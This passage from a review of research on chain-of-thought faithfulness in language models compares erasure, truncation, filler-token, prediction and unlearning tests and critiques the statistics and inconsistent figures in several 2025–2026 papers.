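| ProofWriter (logic) | 76.8, 76.1 | 19.8, 82.3 | Not reported |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 70.8, 70.1 | 28.7, 67.3 | 34.2, 13.8 |

Accuracy fell by less than one point on each dataset. The harmless edits provide the kind of control that LIFT lacks. With standard training, they changed answers about as often as broken reasoning did. After CSR, broken reasoning changed far more answers and harmless edits changed fewer, which is strong evidence against a general increase in fragility. (The metric's name, semantic input similarity, suggests that the researchers paraphrased the question and not the reasoning, in which case the control is less direct.)

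A model could still do well on both measures by recognizing broken logic and switching to any other answer, much as the ERASER wrapper recognized cut texts. It would not have to memorize particular symbols to do this. Models trained on arithmetic signs also changed 71.4 per cent of their answers when the researchers altered comparison signs, against 12.3 per cent with standard training. A better test would count how often the new answer is the one that the altered reasoning implies, such as 28 in the crayon problem. Akter and colleagues give that problem as an example but do not report a rate.

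They also count redundancy as a failure. When GSM8K reasoning contained more than one route to the answer, breaking the reasoning changed only 52.1 per cent of answers, compared with 89.2 per cent when the edit changed an operator that the answer depended on. It is reasonable for a model to keep its answer when a second valid route remains, as the OR model did when it lost one of two equivalent features.

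Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives the standard HotpotQA score as 25.1 per cent in one table and 28.1 in another, and the text reports a calibration gain of at least 2.6 points, but a table shows 0.7. The main effect is much larger than these discrepancies, but it needs independent replication.

### Reasoning rigidity

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used step removal to compare 16 large models on up to six tasks. Necessity is the percentage of steps whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the percentage of steps that reproduce the answer on their own. Their combined measure is:

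step score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

High sufficiency lowers the score because it suggests the other steps were unnecessary. The table gives results for the film-review sentences in SST-2. The last column is the percentage of answers that changed when the researchers shuffled the steps.

| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | Changed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 0.1 |
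| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 22 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 60.7 | 38 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 91 |

Basu and Chakraborty call GPT-5.4's reasoning decorative and o4-mini's genuine, and they credit reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks for the difference. The o4-mini figures are hard to believe. The sufficiency prompt included the full review as well as one reasoning step. A model guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match its earlier answer half the time, but o4-mini did so only 1.6 per cent of the time. Shuffling its few remarks about a film changed 91 per cent of its answers, although their order should hardly matter. One possible cause is that the program failed to parse many of o4-mini's replies and counted them as changed.

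The researchers did find a fault of this kind on a news-classification task, where their program had misread many of Claude Opus's answers. These errors had made the model look dependent on its reasoning. Correcting the program raised the model's measured accuracy from 27 to 86 per cent and lowered necessity from 73 to 3.5 per cent.

They also reject the possibility that models such as GPT-5.4 keep their answers because their reasoning is redundant. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, removing one step changes the answer at most 1/k of the time, so a necessity of 0.1 per cent would require at least 1,000 routes. But the inequality implies at most 1,000 routes. Two are enough to explain a necessity of zero, because if a missing step blocks one, the other still works.

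To measure how easily models are swayed, Basu and Chakraborty showed each model its own reasoning with a wrong answer attached and asked whether it agreed. Models with higher step scores agreed more often, but the correlation was only 0.53 across 11 models and was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). A link is plausible because a model that follows its reasoning may also follow a false conclusion attached to it, but results from 11 models don't establish it.

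Basu and Chakraborty then created the Reasoning Integrity Score by multiplying the step score by the share of wrong answers that the model rejected. The new score correlated with the ability to spot an arithmetic error inserted into the reasoning (0.66, p = 0.026). The step score alone did not correlate significantly with this ability (0.44, p = 0.14). They evaluated the new score on the same 11 models in which they had found the step score's weakness, so the result needs testing on other models, as they acknowledge.

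### Shorter reasoning and inconsistent answers

A different kind of test leaves the reasoning intact. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave a second model the first model's reasoning on one case and asked it to predict the first model's answer on a similar case. They measured faithfulness as the increase in prediction accuracy from seeing the reasoning, divided by the largest possible increase. If accuracy is 70 per cent without the reasoning and 80 per cent with it, the score is 0.10/0.30, or 33 per cent.

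They applied this test to three models before and after training them to reason in fewer words, using three training methods with various length limits. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. The change in faithfulness correlated strongly with the change in how consistently the model answered the same question (0.87), and less strongly with the change in reasoning length (0.46).

The clearest case is predicting diabetes from patient records. The original Olmo3-7B model answered "yes" for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and "no" for 99 per cent of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After training, the model still emphasized glucose in its reasoning but answered "yes" for about half of the prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its consistency fell from 99.4 to 83.5 per cent, and its faithfulness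 score from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent.

An inconsistent model scores badly on this prediction test but can score well on an erasure test. If a model gives its usual answer to a yes/no question 83.5 per cent of the time, two runs will give different answers about 28 per cent of the time (2 × 0.835 × 0.165). An evaluator who altered a reasoning step and had the model rewrite everything after it could mistake this random variation for an effect of the edit. Rerunning the model from the same point without an edit would show how often the answer changes by chance.

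Inconsistency also complicates the prediction test, because even a perfect description of a model's reasons cannot predict random changes. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore estimated the best score that any explanation could achieve, much as Edin and colleagues did for AOPC. In most settings where faithfulness fell, the drop in this upper limit accounted for more than half of the decline.

### Testing the tests

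Zaman and Srivastava measured whether the corruption tests can distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones when it is known which are faithful. They told one copy of a model that the singer Rihanna is a researcher and another copy that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. For the first copy, an explanation that mentions "researcher" is therefore faithful and one that mentions "lawyer" is not.

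Their measure, causal diagnosticity, is the share of such pairs in which a test gives the faithful explanation the higher score. Ties count as half, so chance is 0.5. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first figure in each cell comes from recording only whether the answer changed, and the second comes from recording how far the answer's score fell.

| Test | Fact-checking | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
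|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.496, 0.756 | 0.488, 0.566 | 0.488, 0.468 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493, 0.534 | 0.517, 0.614 | 0.485, 0.542 |
| Filler tokens | 0.500, 0.828 | 0.444, 0.630 | 0.495, 0.682 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.571, 0.556 | 0.531, 0.425 | 0.510, 0.448 |

Tests that recorded only whether the answer changed did little better than chance. This is a problem for the CSR metric and Basu and Chakraborty's necessity metric, which record nothing else. LIFT's scores measure the size of the change, but replacing a step resembles the adding-mistakes test, which did only slightly better than chance here. The filler-token test was the most reliable overall.

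These results are limited to models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, and Zaman and Srivastava wrote most of the explanations themselves to make sure that they mentioned the altered facts. The models also did not always adopt the false facts. They did so least reliably in a fourth task, on analogies, so the table omits it.

The benchmark also shows that damaged text can distort comparisons between models. The original early-answering test keeps the first third of the explanation, often stopping mid-sentence. When Zaman and Srivastava instead shortened explanations so that only complete statements remained, the gap between their two models narrowed on three of the four tasks. Part of the original gap therefore probably came from how the models reacted to sentence fragments.

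### How reasoning differs from input words

The parallel with deleted input words holds better for high scores than for low ones. A large change can come from fragility whether the evaluator damages the input or the reasoning. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret when the evaluator damages the reasoning, because the model still has the question, and the two provide redundant evidence by design. A model may have no way to recover "great" once it is removed from a film review, but it can redo the sum if "20 - 8 = 12" is removed from its reasoning.

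Changing a step also differs from deleting a word because it introduces a falsehood, which a good model may need to resist. Training a model to follow every altered step may therefore make it less likely to recover from real mistakes in its own reasoning, a risk that training it on missing words does not carry.

Truncation has an advantage over deleting words because it leaves the model with more familiar text. A model writes its reasoning from beginning to end, so if the reasoning is cut off after a complete step, the model has already processed the remaining text while writing it, though it would not usually have to answer at that point. A review with random words missing may be unlike anything in the model's training.

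*From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), argues that perturbation tests are unsuitable for the explanations that large language models write. It points out that answers can vary between identical runs and that even removing a comma can change them, which would make a model look too dependent on the altered text. A model may also answer from stored knowledge regardless of what remains in the text, which would make it look too independent. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that this last case could also be evidence of an unfaithful explanation, if the explanation credits words that had no effect. These objections are good reasons to add controls, but the filler-token results suggest that some perturbation tests are still informative.

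In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) also consider stored knowledge. They point out that erasing a step from the text does not erase the knowledge behind it from the model. They instead adjust the model's weights to make the step less likely, then have the model answer without written reasoning. If the answer changes, they conclude that the step reflected knowledge the model had used.

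To check for general damage, the researchers ask the model 20 other questions from the same dataset after each adjustment. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on science exam questions, the adjustments lowered the probability of the targeted steps by an average of 43 per cent, while 98.3 per cent of the answers to other questions stayed the same. A model that changed its answers after any adjustment would fail this check. If the answer to the original question doesn't change, the result is still ambiguous, because the model may know another way to reach that answer. The model also answers without writing any reasoning, so the method can't show whether it would have relied on the written steps, which is the dependence that LIFT and CSR aim to create.
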